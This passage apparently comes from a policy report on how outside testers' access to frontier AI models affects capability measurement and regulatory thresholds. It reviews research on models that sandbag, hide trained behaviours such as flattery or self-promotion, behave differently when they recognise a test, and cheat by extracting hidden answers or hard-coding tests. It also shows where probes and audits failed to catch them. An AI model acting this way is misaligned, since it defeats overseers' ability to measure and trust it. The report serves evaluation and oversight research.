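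One response is to allow results other than pass or fail. The second edition of a guide from Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, introduces decision rules that permit conditional or inconclusive results, and a regulator could likewise send B back for more testing. This seems sensible if another month of work might settle the decision. But someone still has to decide whether the company may release the model during that month, and that decision also depends on who carries the burden of proof.

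### Who gains from deeper testing

Fine-tuning changes only two decisions in the table of models. Model A is released when the developer has the burden of proof, and model C is held back when the regulator has it. This fits a note in the industrial standard that reducing uncertainty benefits the party that has to prove its case.

So the choice of burden also affects how much access developers will want to give. If the developer bears the burden, the company behind A has a strong reason to let outsiders fine-tune the model, because it can't release the model otherwise. If the regulator bears it, none of the three companies gains from allowing fine-tuning, and the company behind C would lose its release by allowing it. As with disclosing test results, a company that expects a bad outcome does better to hold back, so a regulator that takes on the burden because it expects good access should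 first have a legal right to that access.

Putting the burden of proof on the regulator has another weakness here, because the calculation then leaves out the allowance. C scored 45% by prompting, and a regulator who had to prove that it was over the threshold would fail whether prompting had understated its ability by 1 point or 20. The regulator could do better by showing that prompting understates ability by some minimum amount. If it could show that C's true figure was at least 12 points higher, the corrected lower bound would be just over 50%. But the obvious way to show that is to fine-tune C, or at least very similar models.

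### Who sets the allowance

The allowance is the weakest part of the calculation because it is a judgement. A regulator who insisted on an allowance of 30 points after black-box testing would approve only models that scored about 15% or less. If a developer negotiated the allowance down to zero, it could release a model that scored 43%. Whoever sets the allowance therefore regains much of the influence that better access was supposed to remove.

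Fine-tuning limits this influence but doesn't remove it. After fine-tuning, Model A passes with any allowance up to about 7 points, so a regulator who chose 8 instead of 4 would make its result inconclusive again. C fails whatever the allowance, since its lower bound is over 50%. B can't be cleared with 200 tasks even if the allowance is zero. The choice of allowance therefore matters only for models like A, which look safe and might be, and only when the developer has the burden of proof, because a finding that a model is over the threshold doesn't depend on the allowance.

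Engineers have such disputes too, and a companion to the standard, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (Estonian standards body EVS, 2011), gives procedures for suppliers and customers who disagree about a stated measurement uncertainty. But Eurachem acknowledges in a leaflet on bias that it is difficult to give clear guidance when a laboratory leaves a significant bias uncorrected.

Engineers have the large advantage of a known reference. Phillips and colleagues could assume that their machine read 4 micrometres short, because its operator had measured a part of known length 15 times. Testers of a new frontier model have no such reference, because they are trying to find out the model's full ability. It also isn't clear that a model has a single full ability. OIML's guide applies to items with one measurable property that has an essentially unique true value, but the most a model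 can do may keep rising as people put more work into it. A threshold would be easier to apply if it specified the effort as well as the score, for example a month's work by a skilled team. The allowance would then be the gap between what the tester achieved and what that team would achieve.

The best evidence about that gap is a record of how much earlier models' scores rose with further training. A developer has such records for its own models if it has run the comparison, so its private knowledge still matters even when outsiders have full access to the new model. A public testing body could build its own records across several companies. In the example, fine-tuning raised the three scores by 6, 8 and 15 points, and adding the remaining allowance of 4 gives shortfalls of at most 10, 12 and 19. An allowance of 20 was high enough for all three models, although for A it was at least twice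 what was needed. A regulator with many such comparisons could publish the allowance before testing began, in line with the standard's advice that suppliers and customers agree on a method in advance. It could then raise the allowance if a model ever gained more than 20 points. But the record would be a poor guide to a new model that had started sandbagging, because the earlier gains would come from models that weren't sandbagging.

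## Experiments comparing prompting, fine-tuning and access to model internals

The pass/fail calculation needed an allowance because nobody can check how far a new model's score falls short of its full ability. Researchers can measure this shortfall in a model they have altered themselves. They start with a model whose ability they know, make it hide or lose that ability, and give it to testers with different kinds of access. Fine-tuning has usually recovered most of the ability that prompting missed. Testers have found it much harder to tell whether a model is hiding anything at all, and access to its internals has helped less than one might expect.

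### Fine-tuning a model that hides an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) altered several small models, with about 7 billion weights each, so that they performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise answered like a much weaker model. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

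Fine-tuning worked well as long as the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer gives a model less to learn from than a worked solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. When the task was explaining bugs, however, scores rose quickly but stopped well short of what the model could do with the password.

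Results were worse when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The altered models outperformed the model they were copying but often remained far below their own hidden ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same difficulty will arise whenever a model is better at a dangerous task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

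A tester without good demonstrations may still recognise a correct answer, and can then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its attempts at a problem succeed. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining bugs. It did worse in maths, where the weak answers were so rarely correct that there was little to reward.

Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Each version had been through one of eight unlearning methods meant to remove biological knowledge that could be misused. The paper tested every version against five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's activations or weights. The table gives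 scores for the original model and for the best version from each of four unlearning methods. The test was multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
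| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only write prompts would have thought that most of the knowledge was gone. Changing the model brought three of these four versions back to 57% or more. Fine-tuning was especially effective, although it used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, which is so little that it probably revived old knowledge rather than teaching it afresh. Only the Tamper Attack Resistance version stayed below 57%, and it had lost so much general ability that it often struggled to write fluently.

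The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Two of the five original prompt attacks used gradients to choose their wording, which requires white-box access. Fine-tuning still did better, so in this experiment permission to train the model mattered more than the ability to look inside it.

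White-box access did have a smaller benefit. Attacks on activations tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks, so they gave some indication of how well a model would resist untried prompts. When Che and colleagues added results from attacks on activations and weights to a forecast based on prompt attacks alone, the forecast's correlation with the worst outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

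For the best version from each of the eight unlearning methods, the best attack on the model itself beat the best prompt attack by 7 to 40 points. The gap was over 20 points for seven of the eight, so a 20-point allowance for under-elicitation would have been too small for those seven. On the original model, where no ability had been suppressed, the best prompt attack did slightly better than any other attack. How much prompting misses therefore depends heavily on whether someone has tried to suppress an ability, and an outsider may not know that without knowing how the company trained the model.

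### Fine-tuning at full strength

OpenAI has tried fine-tuning on a much larger scale. Before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, with weights that anyone can download and retrain, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and they used OpenAI's best internal training methods. Nobody knew the model's maximum capability, so the result can't be checked against it, but the experiment is closer to what an evaluator of a frontier model would have to do.

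Some of the improvement came from ending refusals. On one set of open-ended biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with o3, an OpenAI model the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and lower on the rest. The two scored about the same on average in four tests by SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after this training.

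Low-effort methods like those that unlocked the password-protected models did little here. For hacking, the researchers briefly tried training on demonstrations and building better tools around the model, but these helped only slightly. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively, so there was probably little left to uncover, and further gains had to come from teaching it something new.

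A few days of fine-tuning access may therefore be enough to uncover a suppressed ability, but building a new one takes data, computing power and experience that few outsiders have. Whether a threshold should count the added ability depends on who could add it. A well-funded attacker could retrain a model whose weights are public. If the weights are private, the attacker would first have to steal them, unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

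The experiment also shows how a developer can keep an advantage even when outsiders have full access. OpenAI calls its training system "field-leading". If that's right, an external evaluator with the same weights but ordinary training methods would probably have got lower scores. One reason for caution about the result is that OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, although it did publish an outline of its method and bring in SecureBio.

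### Telling sandbagging from honest weakness

Fine-tuning can recover an ability without revealing why the model hadn't shown it before. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell when a model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. One group of researchers prepared two models that sandbagged on tests and three that didn't, and gave some of the five harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to mislead the evaluators. A second group of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests affected. They had 160 working hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their activations, then another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune them.

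| Model | Truth | Evaluators' estimate without fine-tuning | Evaluators' estimate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The percentages are the evaluators' stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging. The evaluators probably exaggerated them, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

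Without fine-tuning, the evaluators judged only Oak correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. They were almost sure that Yew was sandbagging, but it was in effect a copy of the small honest model they had for comparison. They had expected Yew to be more capable, so its ordinary failures looked suspicious. Prompting also misled them, because honest models often gained as much from a new prompt as Cedar did, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task.

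Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from each test exposed Cedar and helped to clear Maple. But the evaluators also changed their right answer on Oak to a wrong one. They had the access they needed to catch Oak but ran out of time to train it on the hacking exercises. They trained it on other tests instead, saw no gain in hacking and concluded that it was honest. Taylor and colleagues later found that one hacking demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 points.

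According to Taylor and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* by Felix Hofstätter and others (2025) also found that a few training examples could recover hidden abilities. The two studies differ on whether training a model to stop refusing harmful requests is enough. Hofstätter's group had some success with this, but in Taylor and colleagues' study it didn't improve either sandbagging model, and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier work often used training data much closer to the tests. If their result holds more widely, a helpful-only model (one trained not to refuse) offers little protection against sandbagging.

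Fine-tuning also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the evaluators kept suspecting it. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they only had to repeat the winning moves. Even Oak's gain of about 35 points would have been misleading, since the password raised its score by only 13.

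For a capability threshold, it may not matter whether a gain of 10 points came from sandbagging or from ordinary under-elicitation, because either way the model could do more than it had shown. In the tic-tac-toe result, by contrast, the models had memorized one game without becoming better players. The pass/fail calculation used scores after fine-tuning without correcting for such memorization. A regulator using such a score to prove that a model was over a threshold would have to rule it out, for example by testing the model on fresh tasks that differ from the demonstrations.

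Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging, because this proved easier than detecting it. That seems right for measuring capability, though it leaves a regulator unable to say whether the model had been sandbagging. Their experiment, with one team of evaluators and ten models, counting a practice round, was also too small to show how often evaluators would succeed in general. In the practice round, the sandbaggers were cruder and the honest models had no quirks. With black-box methods alone, the evaluators caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

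### Looking inside the model

Besides stronger attacks, Casper and colleagues expected white-box access to let auditors change a model's activations to expose failures that are hard to trigger through prompts. They also expected auditors to find flaws that nobody had thought to test for by using interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read. Their claims for fine-tuning, which they class as white-box, have held up best.

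They acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, including prompts written by hand. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing white-box attacks on open models and then showing that they also worked on the closed ones. So a tester with only black-box access to a model can still benefit from white-box work on other models.

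The evaluators in the sandbagging game used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones by the model's activations. The probes clearly flagged Cedar, which transcripts and prompting had not done, but the evaluators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. They had some reason for this, since the probes also reacted to double negatives, which Baobab used constantly for innocent reasons, and didn't help with Oak. After the game, the researchers tried other ways of examining the models' internals and found no strong evidence that any of them would have changed the result.

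In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models, 56 in total. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, promoting itself or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it when asked. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

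The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They let the agent control more of the text than a chat window does, for example by writing the start of the model's answer, and used a second AI model to generate varied prompts. Without the second model, the same methods did no better than chat, mainly because the agent used them too little or badly.

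White-box tools had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, five of them raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The worst tool, which changed the activations to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

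In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. One black-box tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

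In other cases, a white-box tool supplied good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A tool that breaks activations into labelled features found some related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may get better results from the same tools, so the study's figures may understate what white-box access can do for a skilled human auditor.

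These findings seem to conflict with the sandbagging game, where black-box methods did badly. One reason may be that flattery and self-promotion show up in ordinary conversation, while a sandbagger's wrong answers look like any other wrong answers. Another may be that every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether a model was clean, and it is much easier to find a fault when one knows there is one. An earlier game by Samuel Marks and others (2025) had a similar limitation. Three of its four human teams found one model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward system, but the game included no honest models designed to cause false alarms.

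Charnock and colleagues cite a study by Che and colleagues to support their claim that access to activations gives more robust results than queries alone, but the largest gains in that study came from fine-tuning. The experiments suggest that, for measuring capability, moving from AL1 to AL2 on Charnock and colleagues' scale, which adds fine-tuning, matters more than moving to AL3. No level of access is clearly best for detecting hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning has worked best against sandbagging, and well-designed black-box tools on behaviours that appear in conversation. Auditors can use activations to decide where to look next, but activations haven't yet supplied evidence strong enough to settle a dispute. *AuditBench* didn't include fine-tuning among its tools, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have worked better still.

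### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists faithfulness to how a system behaves in practice as an advantage of black-box audits. But a model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell when it is being tested, may behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It asks that outside evaluators get the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tuning access and activations. It also asks for versions whose activations the company has altered so that a test seems to the model like real use.

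The most direct evidence comes from a joint project between Apollo Research and OpenAI. When the researchers removed passages from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in which it speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3's belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour. The experiment took more than ordinary black-box access, because the researchers had to read and edit the model's reasoning, but it didn't require access to activations or gradients.

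Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model give more support to the case for white-box access. The model mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, but its activations showed signs that it suspected one 6.5% of the time. An outsider who could only read the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. But nobody knows how often the model really recognised a test, so some of the 6.5% may be false alarms, like those that Baobab's double negatives caused.

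Anthropic also suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research wants outsiders to be able to run this sort of test. Such results should be interpreted with care, because the honesty tool in *AuditBench* also changed activations and led models to confess to things they hadn't done. Suppressing evaluation awareness is a different intervention and may not have this problem, but an evaluator would need to check.

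Apollo Research is mainly concerned with loss of control, where the question is what a model will choose to do. Its argument is fairly strong here. Fine-tuning can't replace an honest observation of the model's behaviour, because the training may change that behaviour. The argument is weaker for capability thresholds. Evaluation awareness lowers a capability score only if the model also underperforms when it recognises a test, and in the experiments so far, fine-tuning on the test's own tasks has overcome underperformance without anyone needing to read the activations.

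None of those experiments used a model that worked out for itself when to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well on tasks where it suspects it is in training and keep sandbagging on others. It might also fail so consistently that reinforcement learning never finds a good answer to reward. For tasks with good demonstrations, performing well in training is what a tester wants. The danger is greatest for open-ended tasks such as research, where testers may have no ideal answer to train on and no reliable way to score the model's attempts.

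Apollo Research also proposes that if a company's own evaluations used a particular form of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Anthropic's results show why evaluators want this, since the company could look for hidden evaluation awareness in ways that outsiders usually can't. The proposal would narrow that gap, but it would itself put a burden of proof on the developer. Apollo Research evaluates models for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

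### How far the results apply to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from a few open models. Che and colleagues used versions of one 8-billion-weight model, Greenblatt and colleagues used models of about 7 billion weights, and the main results in *AuditBench* come from the same 70-billion-weight Llama model as Cedar and Oak. Frontier models are far more capable. More importantly, researchers deliberately put the hidden abilities and behaviours into these models, and a frontier model might come to hide something in a different way.

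Some of the differences would make a frontier model harder to assess. It might hide an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways, and resist attempts to bring the ability out. In a small side experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a hidden ability took two to four times as many examples in models that had hidden it from the start of their training as in models altered afterwards. Good demonstrations will also become scarcer as models become more capable than the people writing the demonstrations.

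Other differences might make the evaluators' job easier. Cedar and Oak didn't have to reason about when to underperform, so their written reasoning revealed nothing. A model that had to decide this for itself might reveal its plan to anyone who could read its reasoning. But some of the successes in *AuditBench* may overstate how well the methods work, because deliberate training on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour that emerges gradually.

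In these experiments, prompting could badly understate a suppressed ability, and fine-tuning was the best available check. That finding does seem likely to carry over. It has held for password-locked models, unlearning and sandbagging, and a plausible reason is that training can reward the model for using an ability that no tester has found the right prompt for. A regulator therefore has good grounds to distrust a low score from prompting alone when the developer could have allowed fine-tuning and didn't.

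In most of these experiments, the researchers chose how much ability to hide. A gap of 40 points therefore shows how much an unlearning method can hide from prompting, but gives little evidence of how much prompting would miss in a typical frontier model. To decide how much to allow for this shortfall, a regulator would need measurements from frontier models not altered for an experiment, ideally taken by testers with different levels of access to the same model.

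## When developers and outsiders measured the same model

Few published results compare how the same frontier model performed with different testers or test set-ups, and even fewer isolate a single difference. Testers may have used different model versions, surrounding software, amounts of computation, tasks or scoring rules. But access often stayed much the same, so the comparisons give some idea of how much scores depend on know-how and resources.

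### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The widest gap concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal as they go. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each turn and passes back its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same non-public games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both results on the same day.

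In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and summarises conversations that grow too long ("compaction"). ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
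|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Suppose this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a 90% threshold. A tester with only the Standard harness would have seen scores rise by 16 points from medium to high effort, then by only 4.5 and 3.4 points, and might reasonably have concluded that Astra was close to its limit. Even with the 20-point allowance from the earlier calculation, the estimate would have been 82.7%, still under the threshold. Spending more wouldn't have helped much either. The six Standard runs cost about $240,000 in total, while each Adapter run cost less than $24,000 and scored over 96%.

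OpenAI had already worked out the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that staff were puzzled when Sol scored 7.8%, because it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. They read some of its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two API settings, one to retain reasoning and one for compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

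OpenAI's advantage here was that it knew how it had trained its models to work, so it could recognise what they lost in ARC Prize's plain harness. Using the settings took no special access, because they are part of the interface OpenAI offers to outside programmers. ARC Prize's low scores weren't the result of carelessness, since it had chosen a plain harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions.

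The Standard harness under-elicited Astra's ability, but nothing suggests that Astra was sandbagging by trying less hard there. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly at these games too. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything either, since it had published the explanation in July. The higher score is the relevant one for a capability threshold, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and an attacker could use them too.

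Confusing the two harnesses can also distort estimates of progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure, which news reports compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

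### Outsiders using the developer's tools

A developer's own software doesn't always get better results from its model than an outsider's does. METR has tested this using time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR usually measures time horizons with two general-purpose harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe, and sceptics had asked whether the products that companies build for their own models would produce longer time horizons.

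METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often each tool came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as chance would predict. Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in 14.5%, so Triframe did better if anything, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) barely changed its result.

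One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also ran both sides of the comparison and describes its set-up of the two products as rough, so Anthropic's or OpenAI's own engineers might have got higher scores with them. Even so, an outside group with ordinary access built test software that was about as good for this purpose as the developers' commercial products.

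The developer's know-how made a moderate difference in a test by CAISI, the American government's testing body. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, so CAISI could run it on its own servers. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer, for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt only asks for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score, and Z.ai had published it alongside the model. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and token budgets.

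### When the scores match and the verdicts differ

CAISI first checked that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics. Testers have no known reference for a new model, and this check partly solves that problem. If an outsider gets the same score as the developer, the outsider's software is probably working, at least for tests of that kind. But the check relies on the developer having reported its score honestly.

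CAISI (2026) made the same check on another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science test. But DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. The gap came mainly from the choice of tests. On the science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a non-public CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones the model did badly on.

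A developer can't train a model on tasks it has never seen, so private tests give outsiders knowledge that the developer lacks. Outsiders would still have needed these tests even with better access to DeepSeek's files. The tests showed that DeepSeek's model was weaker than the company's own results suggested, which matters more to a customer than to a regulator worried about dangerous abilities.

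The testing of GLM-5.2 comes closer to what such a regulator would want to know. Z.ai published no results on hacking, but CAISI tested the model and found it about as capable in this area as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In one test, models had to build working attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI therefore produced evidence about a dangerous capability that Z.ai had not reported on. However, no outsider in these comparisons clearly got a higher score from a model than its developer did on the same test.

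CAISI still didn't measure the most that someone could do with GLM-5.2. It left the model's trained refusals in place, even though anyone with the weights can remove them. Refusals probably didn't lower the browser score much, since the model never refused in the ten tasks where CAISI checked. But CAISI's tests could have missed other abilities that the safety training suppressed.

### Different computation and different models

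In an older disagreement, several conditions changed at once. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, published its own results on 18 April 2025, with a score of about 10% for the released model.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computation or a different set of problems (one version of the benchmark had 180 and a later one had 290). OpenAI had also tested a version of o3 with more computing power than the one it released. Nobody outside the company could say how much of the 15-point gap came from each cause. Some of it probably came from extra computation, since OpenAI's research chief had said the score was achieved with "aggressive" computation settings. An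 outsider with a larger budget might have closed that part of the gap, but couldn't have tested a version that OpenAI hadn't released.

Outsiders have since had some access to unreleased models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to finding a way to mimic sunlight. METR also drew on information from the companies about how their staff used AI agents. The progress report doesn't state how far the internal models were ahead of public ones, so it doesn't help estimate how much a test of the public models would miss.

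### When the model cheats

A tester can see everything a model did and still not know what score to give it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and OpenAI provided more than ordinary access. METR received the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree", the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on ReAct. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

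METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a threshold had been set at 100 hours, Sol would have been under it by that rule and well over it if the cheating counted as success. Leaving the cheating out would have made the result inconclusive, with an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

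Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may only have taken the easier route. Counting it as a success assumes that finding the answer is equivalent to doing the work. METR couldn't check either assumption from the runs it had. Leaving out cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

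Full access to Sol's weights wouldn't have shown which rule was right, because that depends on the threshold's purpose. If a regulator is worried about hacking, a model's ability to break into its own test is relevant evidence, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model can carry out a long research project. A regulator could choose the rule before testing begins, and a tester with enough time could repair the tasks and run them again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, so rewording them might help.

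METR nevertheless concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So when METR's own measurement proved unreliable, it had to depend partly on the developer's results, which made the developer's private knowledge more important again.

### Why these results can't set the allowance

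Much of the know-how in these examples was easy to pass on. Z.ai's prompt is a few lines long, OpenAI's advice on ARC-AGI-3 consists of two settings, and METR received a guide to Codex. A rule could require developers to give outside evaluators their best prompts, settings and test software along with the model. That would make outside testing easier, but developers would still have the duty to produce this part of the evidence.

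It's harder to know whether the developer has handed over its best methods. In most of these cases, the company wanted a high score. OpenAI had good reason to find out why Sol was doing badly at puzzle games and to publish the explanation. If Sol had scored 7.8% on a test of help with biological weapons, the low score might have suited OpenAI. The know-how gap may therefore last longer in tests of dangerous capabilities, where it matters most, but none of these comparisons measures it there.

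The published cases are also a poor sample. A 37-point gap attracts attention, but an outsider whose score matches the developer's may not report it. Evaluators also depend on developers for most early access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. In the Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

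These comparisons can't show whether a 20-point allowance is reasonable after black-box testing, or whether 4 points is enough after fine-tuning, because none involved one outside team with black-box access and another with fine-tuning access to the same frontier model. The gap between Astra's best scores was nearly twice the 20-point allowance, while METR found almost no gap with Claude Code.

A better comparison would use one checkpoint, one set of tasks, one token budget and a scoring rule fixed in advance. An outside team would test the model with the team's own software, then with the developer's, and then after fine-tuning. The gain in score between the first and second rounds would measure know-how, and the gain between the second and third would measure what fine-tuning added. The developer would have to provide the checkpoint, its software, fine-tuning access and enough time for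 all three rounds.

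## How much access and time pre-deployment testers have had

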